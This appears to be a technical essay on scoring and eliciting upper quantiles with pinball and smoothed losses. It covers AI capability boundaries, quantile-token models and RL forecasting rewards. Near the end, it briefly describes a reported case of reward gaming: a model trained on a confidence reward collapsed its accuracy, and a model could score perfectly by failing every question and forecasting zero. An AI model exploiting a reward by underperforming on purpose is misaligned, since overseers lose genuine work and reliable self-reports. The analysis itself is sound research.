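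The theorem is about scores that work for every bounded distribution. If the developer knows something about the shape of the forecaster's beliefs, a smooth loss can be enough. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by Granger that if a distribution has a continuous, symmetric, single-peaked density, any score that depends only on the size of the error, and is lowest when the error is zero, is consistent for the centre. Squared error is smooth and elicits the median in this case. So does the ELF loss at τ = 0.5, because symmetric noise doesn't move the centre of a symmetric distribution. Symmetry doesn't help at the 0.99 level, where 99 percent of the distribution is below the quantile.

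### Smooth losses with a different target

A smooth loss can still be consistent for something other than a quantile. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, studies a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. At level τ, it weights errors by τ when the outcome is above the report and by 1 − τ when it is below, as the pinball loss does. Taggart proves that it is strictly consistent for what he calls a Huber functional, subject to mild conditions. This is the report x at which

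τ × (average capped distance of outcomes above x) = (1 − τ) × (average capped distance of outcomes below x).

Each average is over all outcomes, counting those on the other side of x as zero, and "capped" means that any distance above a cutoff a counts as a. As the cutoff shrinks to zero, all outcomes on a given side count equally and the Huber functional becomes the quantile. As the cutoff grows without limit, distances count in full and the functional becomes the expectile, a version of the mean that weights the two sides unequally.

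For a standard normal distribution at τ = 0.99, the Huber functional with a = 0.2 is about 2.23, and the outcome exceeds it 1.3 percent of the time. The expectile is 1.72, and the outcome exceeds it 4.3 percent of the time. Rounding the kink this way therefore lowers the best report, whereas the ELF loss raises it. Many outcomes above the report are only just above it and count for less than the full cutoff, while nearly all of those below are far away and count in full, so it takes more outcomes above the report to balance the two sides. If the developer treats the answer as a one-in-a-hundred bound, the error is dangerous because outcomes will exceed the bound more often than that.

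Asking forecasters for the Huber functional can be reasonable. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, had no policy on which number its temperature forecasters should report. A team there chose a loss by considering how the public reacts to errors. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but preferred a 9°C error followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Squared error satisfies only the first preference and absolute error only the second, while Huber loss with a cutoff of 3°C satisfies both.

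The best report can therefore depend on the cutoff. In *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality*, Halkiewicz (2025) calculates the best report under the ordinary, symmetric Huber loss for one skewed distribution. As the cutoff rises from near zero to infinity, the best report falls from the median, 0.74, to the mean, 0. For a symmetric distribution, the best report is the same at every cutoff. In *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*, Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on the Huber loss to predict house prices, so they call the outputs Huber quantiles rather than ordinary quantiles.

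### Can a smooth loss be repaired?

The simplest fix is to make the bandwidth h small. The shift is proportional to h², so halving h cuts it by three quarters. For a standard normal distribution, any h below about 0.07 keeps the chance that the outcome exceeds the best report between 0.95 and 1 percent. This may be good enough if the loss needs to be smooth for computational reasons, but otherwise there is little point in smoothing.

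A fixed bandwidth distorts the most precise forecasts the most. With h = 0.05, someone whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 1 has almost no reason to misreport. But if the standard deviation is 0.1, the bandwidth is half the standard deviation, as in the last row of the table. This forecaster would report 0.32 instead of 0.23, and the outcome exceeds 0.32 only 0.07 percent of the time. Setting a separate bandwidth for each forecast would require knowing its spread in advance.

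Smoothing with a kernel that takes negative values in places can also reduce the shift. Fernandes and colleagues show that the bias then shrinks faster than h². But the smoothed loss may no longer be convex, and by the theorem some bias must remain for some distributions.

The developer could instead keep the smoothing and correct the level. For a standard normal distribution and h = 0.2, the chance that the outcome plus noise is at most 2.33 is about 98.55 percent, so setting τ to 0.9855 in the ELF loss makes 2.33 the best report. But the correction depends on the slope of the forecaster's density. If the forecaster's beliefs are exponential with mean 1, the correct level is 0.9893. At 0.9855, they would report 4.30 instead of 4.61, and the outcome would exceed that 1.35 percent of the time, so the correction would turn a slightly cautious bound into one that is too low.

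A developer who knew the forecaster's whole distribution, F, could avoid the shift completely. Halkiewicz describes a loss constructed by Gzyl, the squared distance between transformed values of F at the outcome and at the report. With the right transformation, the best report is the quantile at any chosen level. But the developer would need F to build this loss, and could use F to compute the quantile without asking the forecaster.

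### Changing the scale and keeping the kink

With any strictly increasing g, the expected penalty falls until the quantile and rises after it, because the slope of the expected score is g′(x) × (F(x) − τ). If g is the logarithm, the score depends on the ratio of the outcome to the report. At τ = 0.99, a report of 9 followed by 15 incidents gets a penalty of 0.51, and so does a report of 90 followed by 150. Under the pinball loss, the penalties would be 5.94 and 59.4. The logarithm is useful when outcomes range over several orders of magnitude, and it often has a finite mean when the outcome itself doesn't. For counts that can be zero, log(1 + y) works just as well.

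A result that Ehm and colleagues proved and Taggart restates makes it easier to see what g represents. Suppose that for every threshold θ, the developer will hire extra incident responders if the forecast is above θ. Hiring them unnecessarily incurs a loss of 1 − τ, and failing to hire them when the count exceeds θ incurs a loss of τ. The decision is wrong for exactly the thresholds between the forecast and the outcome. Adding up the losses with equal weight on every threshold gives the pinball loss, and other choices of g weight the thresholds differently. A developer whose response team can handle 20 incidents might put extra weight on thresholds near 20. This would change the loss from an error, but not which forecast is best.

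The pinball loss does have one advantage over the alternatives, which is convexity. Halkiewicz shows that when outcomes can be any real number, it is the only convex loss in this family, apart from rescaling it or adding a term that depends only on the outcome. Fitting a model to data with one of the others may therefore get stuck in a local minimum. A forecaster who knows their own distribution doesn't have this problem, because their expected penalty has no local minimum other than the global one.

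### Weighting cases without moving the target

The developer can also weight some forecasts more heavily, but the weight must not depend on the outcome. Gneiting proves that multiplying a consistent score by a weight w(y) makes it consistent for the quantile of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to w(y) f(y), where f is the forecaster's density. Suppose a forecaster believes that damage is exponential with mean 1, and the developer, who cares more about bad quarters, multiplies each quarter's penalty by that quarter's damage. The forecaster's best report at τ = 0.99 then rises from 4.61 to 6.64, a level the forecaster believes damage has only a 0.13 percent chance of exceeding.

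A weight based on information available before the outcome leaves the best report unchanged, and it can make estimation more efficient. The most efficient weight for each case is the density at the true quantile, as Fernandes and colleagues explain. The quantile can be estimated more precisely when outcomes are packed tightly around it, so those cases should count for more. Suppose a developer estimates one adjustment that applies to all its products, and incident counts are ten times as spread out for half of the products as for the other half. Density weights would reduce the variance of the estimate by 40 percent compared with the plain pinball loss.

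Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, arrive at the same weight for a different reason. They work on conformal prediction, a method that gives prediction ranges with guaranteed average coverage, and they want coverage to be right for each kind of case as well. If an estimated quantile is off by a small amount e, coverage is off by about f × e, where f is the density at the quantile, so the squared coverage error is about f²e². The excess pinball loss is about ½fe², so multiplying the loss by f makes the two proportional. Plain pinball loss gives too little weight to high-density cases, where a small quantile error changes coverage a lot.

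Chen and Li estimate the density from two quantiles, one slightly above the target level and one slightly below. If the values of these quantiles are close together, the density between them is high. At the 0.99 level, the upper one has to be around the 0.995 quantile, which is even harder to estimate than the target. Fernandes and colleagues warn that earlier methods of estimating the density, and the efficient estimator Komunjer and Vuong proposed in 2010, perform poorly with many predictors. Their own method avoids this problem by using the linear structure of the quantile model.

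When eliciting forecasts, the weights should not come from the forecaster being scored. If the developer calculated the density from the forecaster's own 0.985 and 0.995 quantiles, the forecaster could state a gap ten times wider between them and cut the weight, and so the penalty on the 0.99 quantile, by a factor of ten.

### What consistency costs in efficiency

Requiring a consistent loss need not make estimates of a single quantile less accurate in large samples. *The Efficiency Gap* (Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel, 2020) compares estimators that minimise a consistent loss with a broader class that solves equations, for example by setting the average gap between coverage and τ to zero. For one quantile, the best estimators of the two kinds are equally efficient. For two quantiles estimated jointly, or a quantile together with expected shortfall, the best equation-based estimator is often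 more accurate. One reason is that every consistent loss for two quantiles is the sum of a loss for each. Someone who fits a joint model of the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles by minimising a consistent loss, smooth or not, may therefore lose some accuracy.

But these alternatives don't provide the small-sample gain that smoothing does. With no predictors, the density weight is the same for every observation, so it doesn't change the estimate. Changing g doesn't change it either, because the slope of the average score still changes sign where the share of observations at or below x reaches τ. Every strictly consistent score then gives the same sample quantile. A developer with forty quarters of incident counts and no predictors would get the same estimate from the logarithmic score as from the pinball loss.

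## What happens when quantile losses are fitted to AI capability data or used to train models?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use a smoothed pinball loss to estimate what benchmark score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Models with the same compute can score very differently, because developers refine them in different ways after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of compute, which they call a capability boundary.

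### Fitting the boundary

They combine about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, with more than 2,000 models that they evaluated themselves. The six benchmarks include instruction following, expert-level science questions and competition mathematics. Their smoothed pinball loss is the ELF loss with τ = 0.98. They set the amount of smoothing with κ, which is 1/h, and choose κ = 50, so the bandwidth is 0.02 on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. The boundary itself is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

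q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz))).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training. β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. When fitted to data from all dates together, the boundary at 10²⁴ operations is 83 percent on the instruction-following benchmark and 54 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues chose a high quantile over the maximum because a single odd model can set the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on the mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 percent. The maximum also tends to rise as more people submit models, even if the models don't improve. But a boundary that excludes the top 2 percent is a poor guide for someone worried about the most capable model.

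To test the boundary, they grouped the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. They measured coverage separately for each bin of models with similar compute. The table shows the absolute coverage errors averaged over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

| Boundary | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
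|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.0062 |
| A constant for each bin | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.0050 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points | 0.0049 |

An error of 2.2 points is weak evidence of a good fit, because a boundary at 100 percent for every level of compute would cover every model and so have an error of exactly 2 points. That boundary would be useless, and the pinball loss does penalize it. If models scored 40 percent on average, the boundary's loss would be 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. Small bins also add noise. With 50 independent models in a bin, even the true 0.98 quantile would have an average absolute error of about 1.5 points.

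On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target from one period to the next. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on instruction following, too many later models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest pair of periods. Models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves also exceeded the mathematics boundary, mainly at high compute.

A separate analysis of scores by model size and release date suggests how far the ceiling moved. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted 0.98 quantile rises from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on the mathematics problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on a test of broad knowledge. Some of this increase comes from training models of the same size on more text. But training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and the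 undated curve gives 54 percent for that budget. That curve was fitted to a pool of models from before and after most of the improvement.

### What κ = 50 does to the boundary

Smoothing with κ = 50 has the same effect on the target as adding logistic noise with a scale of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, to every score. Suppose that scores at one level of compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 0.98 quantile is then 10.3 points above the mean, but the smooth loss reaches its minimum at 12.8 points above the mean. The table gives the same calculation for other values of κ.

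| κ | Noise scale | Rise in the target | Share of models above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | less than 0.01 points | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.7 points | 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.5 points | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 11.5 points | practically none |

At κ = 50, the boundary intended as the 98 percent level is therefore close to the 99.5 percent level. It rises less if the real scores are more spread out or have a heavier upper tail.

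Zhang and colleagues refitted the sigmoid with κ between 20 and 1,000, on the mathematics problems and on one of the stable benchmarks. Once κ was moderate, changing it had only a mild effect on next-period loss and coverage. Penalizing the curve's parameters too heavily did more harm. When they selected κ using held-out data from the same period, the value was usually 20 or 50, and the next-period results hardly changed.

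This is reassuring about their main conclusions, but it doesn't show that the boundary stayed in the same place. In the illustration, lowering κ from 1,000 to 20 raises the target by 11.5 points but changes coverage by only 2, because coverage can't exceed 100 percent. They also evaluate the boundaries with the smoothed loss, which favours the shifted target.

One reported result would be consistent with an upward shift. Without smoothing, a constant fitted to a bin of n models has coverage within 1/n of 98 percent on those same models. With 100 models per bin, the coverage error would be at most 1 percentage point, but the average error was 1.7 points. Small bins or the parameter penalty could also explain the larger error.

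On mathematics, the 2.5-point shift from smoothing is trivial next to the change over time, which raised the ceiling from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. On the stable benchmarks, the errors from smoothing and from change over time could be similar in size, and they can cancel. If a boundary meant for the 98 percent level is really at 99.5 percent, and 2 percent of next year's models exceed it, its coverage looks perfect even though the share of models above it has roughly quadrupled. A developer using the boundary as a warning sign should therefore fit it with a larger κ, or with the plain pinball loss, and refit it often.

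### Training language models to output quantiles

In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train language models to predict a distribution of numbers from a text. One task is to predict the prices of an Airbnb listing from its description, and another is to predict how long a question on the programming site Stack Overflow will take to get answers.

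Earlier models computed every quantile from one shared summary of the text. Zhu and colleagues append 99 special tokens to the text, one for each quantile level from 0.01 to 0.99. Each token can draw on different parts of the text, and a single linear formula turns each token's final internal state into an estimate of its quantile. They also add eight similar examples to the input, each with nine quantiles of its outcomes.

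On the Stack Overflow task, the similar examples cut a 4-billion-parameter model's average percentage error from 267 to 99, and the quantile tokens cut it further to 84. This average covers only quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The tokens also made the interval between the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles six times narrower, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often outcomes fell inside that interval.

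A better check is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the pinball losses at all quantile levels. The tokens improved it on Stack Overflow, but on Airbnb they made it slightly worse for the two largest models.

### Labels that are themselves estimates

Zhu and colleagues use training examples that each have several observed outcomes, such as one listing's price in different months. They first compute quantiles from these outcomes, then train the model to match them. They prove that the pinball loss is the wrong loss for this second step.

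The pinball loss at level τ elicits the τ-quantile of whatever number it compares with the answer. If that number is the true quantile q plus an estimation error, the best answer is q plus the τ-quantile of the error. With M outcomes behind each label, the error is approximately normal, with the standard error of a sample quantile. The model therefore learns

q + z × √(τ(1 − τ)/M) / f,

where z is the τ-quantile of a standard normal distribution and f is the density of the outcome at q. Above the median, z is positive, so the loss inflates the answer. With raw outcomes in place of estimated quantiles, this bias disappears.

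For standard normal outcomes with τ = 0.99 and M = 1,000, the standard error is 0.118 and z is 2.33. The answer rises from 2.33 to 2.60, and outcomes exceed it 0.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 1 percent. The formula is less accurate at M = 100, but an exact calculation gives an answer of about 2.97, which outcomes exceed only 0.15 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues recommend absolute error for such labels, which makes the model learn the median label. This works if M is large, because the errors are then symmetric around zero. But they accept examples with as few as four outcomes, and the largest of four outcomes is usually far below the 0.99 quantile. If outcomes are standard normal and M = 4, the model learns to answer about 1.0, which outcomes exceed 16 percent of the time. Their tests wouldn't reveal this, because they compute the test quantiles from equally small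 samples.

In the paper's experiment on the Airbnb data, pinball loss on the estimated quantiles gave 95 percent intervals about 43 times as wide as those from absolute error. I doubt that label noise is the main reason, because pinball loss on just the median price of each listing gave intervals of almost the same width. Under the paper's theory, the intervals from median prices should shrink towards a point as M grows.

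A likelier cause is that listings with similar descriptions have very different prices. With pinball loss, the model then learns to predict a price that few such listings exceed, whereas with absolute error it learns to predict the upper quantile of a typical listing. Someone who has only the description and wants a bound on the price needs the pinball version's wider range. The variation in prices would also explain why the pinball versions had the better CRPS.

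The same problem arises if a developer trains a model on upper quantiles stated by experts. Suppose the experts' 0.99 quantiles for the number of incidents next quarter are normally distributed, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. Pinball loss at τ = 0.99 would teach the model to predict 13.7, which is higher than 99 percent of the experts' answers. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4, the chance of exceeding 13.7 is less than 0.01 percent. Training with absolute error would teach the model to predict 9, the median of the experts' answers.

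If experts tend to set their bounds too low, the inflation might happen to help, but its size depends on how much they disagree, not on how wrong they are. Once actual incident counts are available, the developer can train on them with the pinball loss.

Estimated success rates cause a similar bias. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), one baseline applies the pinball loss to the share of attempts in which a language model solves a mathematics problem. If the true chance of success is 50 percent and each label comes from eight attempts, the 0.9 quantile of the labels is 75 percent. The baseline would learn 75 percent as an upper bound on a chance that is actually 50 percent.

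*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses the pinball loss to predict the quantiles of a language model's numerical answers from its internal states. The training labels are individual numbers sampled from the model. These are raw outcomes, so the loss is appropriate. But the predicted quantiles describe the spread of the model's answers, which may be much narrower than the real uncertainty.

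### Quantile scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the forecasts it writes. The model samples several answers, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A developer could use the negative of the pinball loss as the reward for a stated 0.99 quantile. The closest work from 2026 instead rewards forecasts of whole distributions, intervals or probabilities.

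Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sample twelve numerical answers to a question, treat them as a distribution, and reward each answer by how much it improves the distribution's CRPS. For example, with just three answers of 3, 4 and 8 and a true value of 5, the 4 and the 8 each earn 0.36 and the 3 earns 0.11. The 8 earns as much as the 4, even though it is furthest from the true value, because it is the only answer above 5.

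Across five datasets, the 90 percent intervals had an average coverage error of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42 for a reward based on squared error. All three figures were calculated after the same statistical adjustment of the spread.

This reward is less suitable for upper quantiles. Park and colleagues divide the sum of distances between K answers by 2K², and this sum includes each answer's distance of zero from itself. The reward for spread is therefore only 1 − 1/K times what it should be. The best distribution under this reward has no answers above the 1 − 1/(2K) quantile of the true distribution, which is the 95.8 percent level when K = 12. Dividing by 2K(K − 1) would remove the bias.

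They also tried the pinball loss with an added output layer that predicts the quantiles directly. This version reached a rank correlation of 0.58 on predicting the speed of code, compared with 0.66 for their reward. The output layer may explain the gap more than the loss does, since a similar layer trained with squared error reached only 0.23.

Interval scores have also been used in rewards, though not for a language model. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a model for tables of data with a reward that includes one. For a 98 percent interval, the usual interval score is the width plus 100 times the distance of any miss, which is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. But the reward also has separate terms for width and coverage, which can change which interval is best. For example, counting the width twice in the usual score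 would lower the best upper end from the 0.99 quantile to the 0.98 quantile.

The training algorithm can do more damage. A common method called GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) skip the division because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which answers happen to be in the group.

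The division could badly distort forecasts of an upper quantile. Suppose τ is 0.99 and a model's sampled answers are 9 and 10 incidents. If 4 incidents happen, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.06, so 9 does better by 0.01. If 15 happen, the penalties are 5.94 and 4.95, so 10 does better by 0.99. The division makes these two differences the same size, which removes the 99-to-1 weighting. The model is then pushed down whenever the outcome is below its answers and up equally hard whenever the outcome is above them. As long as the sampled answers are close together, they drift towards the median, which is 4 incidents here, instead of the 0.99 quantile, which is 9.

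Turtel and colleagues also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because that penalty makes the model trade accuracy against staying close to its old answers. If the original model's upper quantiles are too low, the penalty helps keep them low.

Even without these distortions, rewards that are highest on average for the same honest forecast can produce different forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five proper scores on about 7,000 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on 965 others. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 11.0 points before training. It fell to 4.3 points with the logarithmic score and 5.7 with the Brier score, but only to 9.5 with a score that puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the smaller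 differences may be noise. Still, the pinball loss and its logarithmic version might also train different forecasters, although both are minimized at the same quantile.

A proper score can also fail when a model forecasts its own performance, because the model can improve its score by performing worse. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model answers questions and states how confident it is in each answer. In one set of results, training that rewarded only the Brier score of the stated confidence reduced accuracy from 11 percent to 0.1 percent and average calibration error from 45 points to less than 1. A model that always answers wrongly and states zero confidence gets a perfect score. A model given a pinball reward for forecasting an upper quantile of its own benchmark score could also get a perfect score by failing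 every question and forecasting zero.

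## How strongly does the score penalise a wrong upper quantile?

The expected pinball loss is lowest at the honest quantile, but in the upper tail, reporting a different value usually raises it very little. If a forecaster with normally distributed beliefs gives their 95th percentile when asked for their 99th, their expected loss rises by about 0.011 standard deviations per forecast. About 95 percent of the time, they get a smaller penalty than if they had been honest.

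### The excess loss

The slope of the expected pinball loss at a report t is F(t) − τ. Adding up this slope between the honest quantile q and the actual report x gives the excess loss:

excess loss = ∫ (F(t) − τ) dt, from t = q to t = x.

This is the area between the curve F and a horizontal line at height τ. Close to q, the curve rises by about f(q) per unit, where f is the density, so the area is roughly a triangle:

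excess loss ≈ f(q) × (x − q)² / 2.

The penalty for a small error is therefore proportional to the density at the quantile, which is low in the tail. For a standard normal distribution, missing the median by 0.68 raises the expected loss by 0.089. At the 0.99 quantile, reporting 0.68 too low raises it by 0.011, and reporting 0.68 too high raises it by 0.004. Both tail penalties are small even though the loss weights underestimates 99 times as heavily per unit as overestimates. Outcomes above the true quantile are 99 times rarer than outcomes below it, so the two effects cancel there.

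For whole-number counts, the excess loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, but it can still be small. The forecaster with Poisson beliefs has an excess loss of only 0.011 from reporting 8 instead of 9.

Steinwart and Christmann prove a bound in the other direction, from the excess loss to the distance between the report and the quantile. They assume that outcomes lie in a bounded range, which they scale to run from −1 to 1. If the density is at least b everywhere within a distance a of the quantile, then

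|x − q| ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / (a × b)).

A low excess loss therefore guarantees an accurate report, but only weakly where b is small. The density of a normal distribution is 15 times lower at the 0.99 quantile than at the median, so for the same excess loss and the same a, the bound is about four times looser. One version of the theorem bounds the average distance over many different cases by 2 × √(A × average excess loss), where A is the average of 1/(a × b). A few products with very uncertain incident counts can make A large, and then a good average score is weak evidence that the individual forecasts were accurate.

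### Reporting the 95th percentile instead of the 99th

For standard normal beliefs, the 0.99 quantile is 2.33 and the 0.95 quantile is 1.64. At τ = 0.99, the expected pinball loss is 0.0267 for the honest report of 2.33 and 0.0373 for the low report of 1.64, a difference of 0.0107. The triangle formula gives only 0.0062, because the density is almost four times as high at 1.64 as at 2.33.

On 95 percent of outcomes, the outcome is below 1.64, so both reports are too high and the low report's penalty is smaller by 0.007. In the few cases where the outcome is above 2.33, the low report's penalty is larger by 0.67.

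The standard deviation of the difference between the two penalties is 0.093, nearly nine times its mean. For the mean difference to be two standard errors from zero, the number of independent resolved forecasts has to be about

(2 × 0.093 / 0.0107)² ≈ 300.

The table repeats the calculation for other wrong reports.

| Report when asked for the 0.99 quantile | Excess loss | Share of outcomes on which it beats the honest report | Forecasts needed for two standard errors |
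|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (0.90 quantile) | 0.034 | 90% | 100 |
| 1.64 (0.95 quantile) | 0.011 | 95% | 300 |
| 2.05 (0.98 quantile) | 0.0012 | 98% | 2,500 |
| 2.58 (0.995 quantile) | 0.0007 | 1% | 3,400 |
| 3.09 (0.999 quantile) | 0.0045 | 1% | 300 |

These numbers are optimistic because, with 300 forecasts, the observed difference reaches two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 600 forecasts. At one forecast a quarter, even 300 take 75 years. A developer could collect 300 in ten quarters by forecasting thirty quantities each quarter, but they would provide as much evidence as 300 independent forecasts only if the outcomes were independent, and one jump in capability could push many of them up together.

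The required number grows as the error shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion to the excess loss. Under the same assumptions, Steinwart and Christmann's second main inequality limits the average squared difference between the two penalties to at most 4/(a × b) times the excess loss. The noise therefore shrinks along with the error, but not fast enough to keep the required number constant.

Counting how often outcomes exceed the bound would reveal this fault sooner. In 60 independent forecasts, outcomes have a 2 percent chance of exceeding a true 0.99 quantile three or more times, and a 58 percent chance of exceeding a 0.95 quantile that often. But a forecaster can manipulate this count with useless answers, which the pinball loss penalises, so it makes sense to check both.

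With so little data, the verdict depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Fissler and colleagues describe two rules a regulator could use when comparing a bank's risk forecasts with a standard method. The first accepts the bank's forecasts unless they are demonstrably worse, and the second rejects them unless they are demonstrably better. With twenty quarterly forecasts, the first rule would pass most forecasters who report the 95th percentile, and the second would fail most honest forecasters.

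A larger penalty makes dishonesty more expensive but no easier to detect. If the developer deducts $1,000 from a bonus for each standard deviation of pinball loss, the low report costs the forecaster about $11 a quarter on average, so even a small benefit from reporting low would outweigh it. At $100,000 per standard deviation, the low report costs about $1,070, but an honest forecaster would lose about $34,000 on average in the 1 percent of quarters when the outcome exceeds their bound. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) notes that scores encourage honest reports from risk-neutral forecasters. A forecaster who dislikes large losses would report a bound above their honest quantile.

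### Does smoothing make the penalty stronger?

Smoothing the loss hardly changes these results unless the bandwidth is large enough to shift the target. With the ELF loss and h = 0.05, the low report's average loss is 0.0110 higher than the honest report's, yet the low report still scores better on 94 percent of outcomes. It takes about 280 forecasts to tell the two apart.

With h = 0.2, the penalty rises to 0.016 and the number of forecasts needed falls to about 120. But this loss is lowest at 2.48, so part of the improvement comes from rewarding a higher bound than the developer asked for. Lowering τ to 0.9855 corrects for this, though only for these beliefs, and brings the number to about 190. That is still a real reduction, but collecting that many quarterly forecasts would take 47 years.

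### Tail properties that no score can check

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function can elicit the worst possible outcome or the tail index, which describes how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. They call such quantities max-functionals. If a forecaster is unsure which of two distributions is right and combines them, the max-functional of the combined distribution is the larger of the two values, however little weight the distribution with the larger value gets.

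For example, suppose that damage can't exceed $1 million under one theory and $1 billion under another. For anyone who gives the second theory any weight, the worst possible outcome is $1 billion. If a score did elicit the worst case, "$1 million" would have the better expected score under the first theory and "$1 billion" would have the better one under the second. As weight moves from the first theory to the second, the difference between the two expected scores changes smoothly from one sign to the other, so it is zero at some weight in between. But "$1 billion" should be strictly better at that weight too, which is a contradiction.

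Under fairly mild conditions, no finite list of scoreable quantities determines a max-functional, so asking several questions doesn't help. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't help either, because under any proper scoring rule a forecaster can mix a tiny probability of a much heavier tail into their honest forecast with almost no effect on their expected score. With the logarithmic score, adding a one-in-10,000 chance of unlimited damage worsens the expected score by at most about 0.0001.

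The same reasoning applies to leaving out a real danger, which is the more worrying mistake. If a catastrophe scenario has probability λ, the expected penalty for omitting it is at most λ times what it would be if the scenario were certain. The forecaster therefore has less reason to include the scenario as λ shrinks.

A quantile at a fixed level can still be scored. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of arbitrarily large damage to a standard normal distribution moves the 0.99 quantile only from 2.326 to 2.330. This insensitivity to remote possibilities is part of why the quantile can be scored, but it also means that a forecast of it gives no indication of them. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often need high quantiles in practice and use the tail index only to extrapolate to those quantiles. They also warn that even when a quantity is elicitable, average scores can be too noisy at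 realistic sample sizes, as happens in the normal example.

### How bad is it when the bound fails?

Conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst 1 percent of quarters, shows how bad those quarters would be, which a 0.99 quantile doesn't. For the Poisson forecaster it is 10.2.

Gneiting's proof that no score can elicit expected shortfall on its own uses a condition that every elicitable quantity must satisfy. If the quantity has the same value under two distributions, it must have that value under any mixture of them, because a report that minimises the expected penalty under both also minimises any weighted average of the two penalties.

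Conditional value-at-risk fails this test. Suppose that under one theory, damage will be exactly $10 million. Under another, there is a 0.5 percent chance of $20 million in damage and otherwise none. Half of the second theory's worst 1 percent is $20 million and half is zero, so the worst 1 percent averages $10 million under both theories. Someone who thinks the theories are equally likely assigns a 0.25 percent chance to $20 million and a 50 percent chance to $10 million, so the worst 1 percent of their forecast averages $12.5 million.

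The problem disappears if the forecaster reports the quantile as well. *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, a 2013 comparison of standard risk measures, observes that once the quantile is fixed, the average beyond it is an ordinary expected value. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, go further and derive the scores that elicit both numbers at once. They work with financial returns, where the bad tail is the lower one. For harms that are always positive, one member of their family of scores is

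S = log(e) + [v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − τ)] / e,

where v is the reported quantile, e is the reported average beyond it and y is the outcome.

The expression in square brackets equals the outcome plus 1/(1 − τ) times the pinball loss. Its expected value is therefore lowest when v is the honest quantile, and that minimum is the conditional value-at-risk, c. This leaves log(e) + c/e to minimise, which is lowest at e = c. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting both numbers honestly, provided the quantile is unique and the mean is finite.

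The score is noisy, though. If the Poisson forecaster reports 9 and 10.2, the penalty is 3.2 in any quarter with 9 incidents or fewer, 13 with 10 incidents and 62 with 15. Only the few quarters above the bound provide any information about severity. The method also can't rank two forecasters on severity alone, because "only joint estimates" of the two quantities can be compared (*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, 2017).

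Another option is to ask for several quantiles and score each with the pinball loss. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of all the quantiles above level τ, so averaging a few of them approximates it. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses this idea to check forecasts of conditional value-at-risk by testing several quantiles together. For a standard normal distribution, the quantiles at 0.99, 0.9925, 0.995 and 0.9975 average 2.54, and the true value is 2.67. The approximation is worse for heavy tails. If the chance of exceeding y is 1/y², the same four quantiles average 13.9 and the true value is 20.

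If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, conditional value-at-risk is also infinite, so a developer can only ask for quantiles. The modified pinball loss in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* can still score them, and the excess-loss formula still holds because it depends only on F between the two reports.

### Harms that nobody observes or that someone prevents

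If nobody finds out how many incidents a quarter had, the developer can't compute a penalty for that quarter. This leaves fewer forecasts to score, but it doesn't harm the forecaster's incentive if the chance that a count is missing doesn't depend on the count itself, given what the forecaster knew.

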